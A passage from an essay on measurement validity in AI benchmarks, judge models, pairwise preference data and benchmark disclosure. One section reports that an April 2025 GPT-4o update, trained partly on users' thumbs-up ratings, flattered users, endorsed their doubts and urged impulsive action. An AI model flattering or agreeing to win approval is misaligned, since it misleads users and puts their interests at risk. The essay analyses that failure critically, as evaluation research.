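| Define what they measure | 78.2 |
| Give some evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
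| Use human ratings for at least part of the score | 13.0 |
| Use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0 |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10 |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned qualities whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% figure is also generous, because the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence. One of their examples is User Reported Scenarios, whose creators suggested that its design captures users' intents better. Such a suggestion is weak evidence, although the benchmark also had some evidence from human choices.

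The reviewers also had to make judgment calls, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52). The review left out tests that companies publish without peer review, so it may miss some that buyers rely on. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of that subject, but they want more evidence before anyone reads its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

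Researchers who study text generation now use judge models more often than human evaluation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers. The share of papers using judge models rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a judge model, checked it against human judgments. The judges' scores matched people's views of overall quality much better than their views of specific qualities such as fluency. The scores are therefore less useful to a user who cares about one particular quality than the overall correlations suggest.

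*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a multidisciplinary review, reports a more basic objection from some critics, who think it deceptive to call any dataset a test of general ability because every dataset reflects somebody's choice of tasks. Disclosing that choice would answer much of this criticism, though readers shown a single headline number would still be tempted to ignore the disclosure.

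### When users' approval trained a flatterer

A valid measure of what users like could still be a bad thing to train a model on. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

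OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery down. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 1 and gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer scores higher, at 1.2 to 1.1. If its weight is 1, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.4.

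OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well.

In Messick's terms, the standard tests underrepresented good behavior, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably varied with how agreeable an answer was. The trial with users couldn't easily expose the second problem because it also relied on these ratings and on choices between answers, and a criterion that shares a test's bias tends to make the test look valid.

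The case is weaker evidence against user feedback in general. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects. User feedback after the release was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control.

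There are good reasons for scores to reflect what users want. Users know what they need an answer for, and any other standard also reflects somebody's preferences, usually those of a developer or an annotator. Wanting a two-line answer instead of a two-page one isn't a mistake for an expert to correct. Two years later, PRISM's participants also liked the models trained on their ratings.

These reasons are strongest for length, tone and format, where the user can see what she gets and bears most of the consequences. They are much weaker for facts she can't check, or for advice that encourages an angry person to send a threatening letter, because the recipient doesn't get to rate the advice. In these cases, developers need a standard that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

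The two standards should not be added into one total, because enough charm can then make up for a false statement. Setting a minimum for accuracy and safety, and letting users' preferences decide among the answers that meet it, would avoid this. OpenAI moved in that direction after the withdrawal, when it said it would block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even if trials with users look good.

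### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Better raters wouldn't solve every problem, because some wishes concern how a model behaves across many replies. For example, users may want a model that praises only good business plans, since praise is worthless from a model that praises every plan. A rater who compares two replies to a single plan can't express that wish, and may reasonably choose the warmer reply each time because the plan may be good.

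*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Its main example is a rule for whom an automated vehicle should spare. A person may want the rule to avoid harming some groups disproportionately, but what this requires in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons of single cases can miss such wishes entirely, even when the researcher knows that people may have them.

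Forced choices also hide the difference between being torn and not caring. Flanigan and Si therefore add up the reasons for each option separately. Here is how that might look for the two sleep answers, and for two answers that differ by a comma:

| | Reasons for the first | Reasons for the second | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long sleep answer | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
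| With or without a comma | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it gives nearly even odds for both pairs. The sum shows that the person has strong reasons on both sides about sleep and almost none about the comma. A developer could address the conflict over sleep by having the model ask which kind of answer she wants, but wouldn't need to do anything about the comma.

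In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn their preferences accurately. They mainly studied simple, high-stakes decisions, so it is unclear how often people who rate chatbots feel torn. Adding buttons for "both have something I want" and "I don't care" to a voting site would be an easy way to find out.

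### What a benchmark or reward-model report should disclose

The checklist by Bean and colleagues asks test-makers to define what they measure, explain how they chose the tasks, and report uncertainty. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, adds the software and settings used to run the models, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. He began his audit out of frustration with papers that report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without enough detail to explain why. The findings on length and on users' wants suggest some further items. For the two-part benchmark above, the disclosures could look like this:

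| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Adults prefer these answers to their own requests for advice |
| What the score leaves out | Whether the advice worked, and any request with images |
| Source and weight of each part | 500 expert problems and 500 requests from app users, with separate scores |
| Who judged and what they knew | 60 users who judged answers to their own requests and how often they agreed |
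| Checks on any judge model | Agreement with those users for each quality, and results after swapping or padding answers |
| Uncertainty | Model B leads on advice by 15 points, give or take 4 |
| Settings | Model version, instructions and length limit |

A report on a reward model should also include the quality of a model's answers after training on the reward, since good scores on a fixed set of answers can't guarantee it. It should state whether the training data recorded what people had asked for or only which answer they chose.

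Releasing the questions, answers and scores item by item would let outsiders check much of this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that totals for a whole benchmark give too little evidence about what it measures. With individual results, readers could recompute the ranking using their own weights or check whether longer answers scored higher. But developers can then train on the published questions, so Bean and colleagues recommend holding some back. Test-makers could publish each batch of questions when a new batch replaces it.

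Outside checks can also go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which tested validity by making small changes to the benchmarks. They found that software details not visible in the reported numbers could produce the audit's conclusions. None of the results passed all six of their checks. The audit covered only two models, so it can't show how common the problem is, but auditors have good reason to publish their code with their findings.
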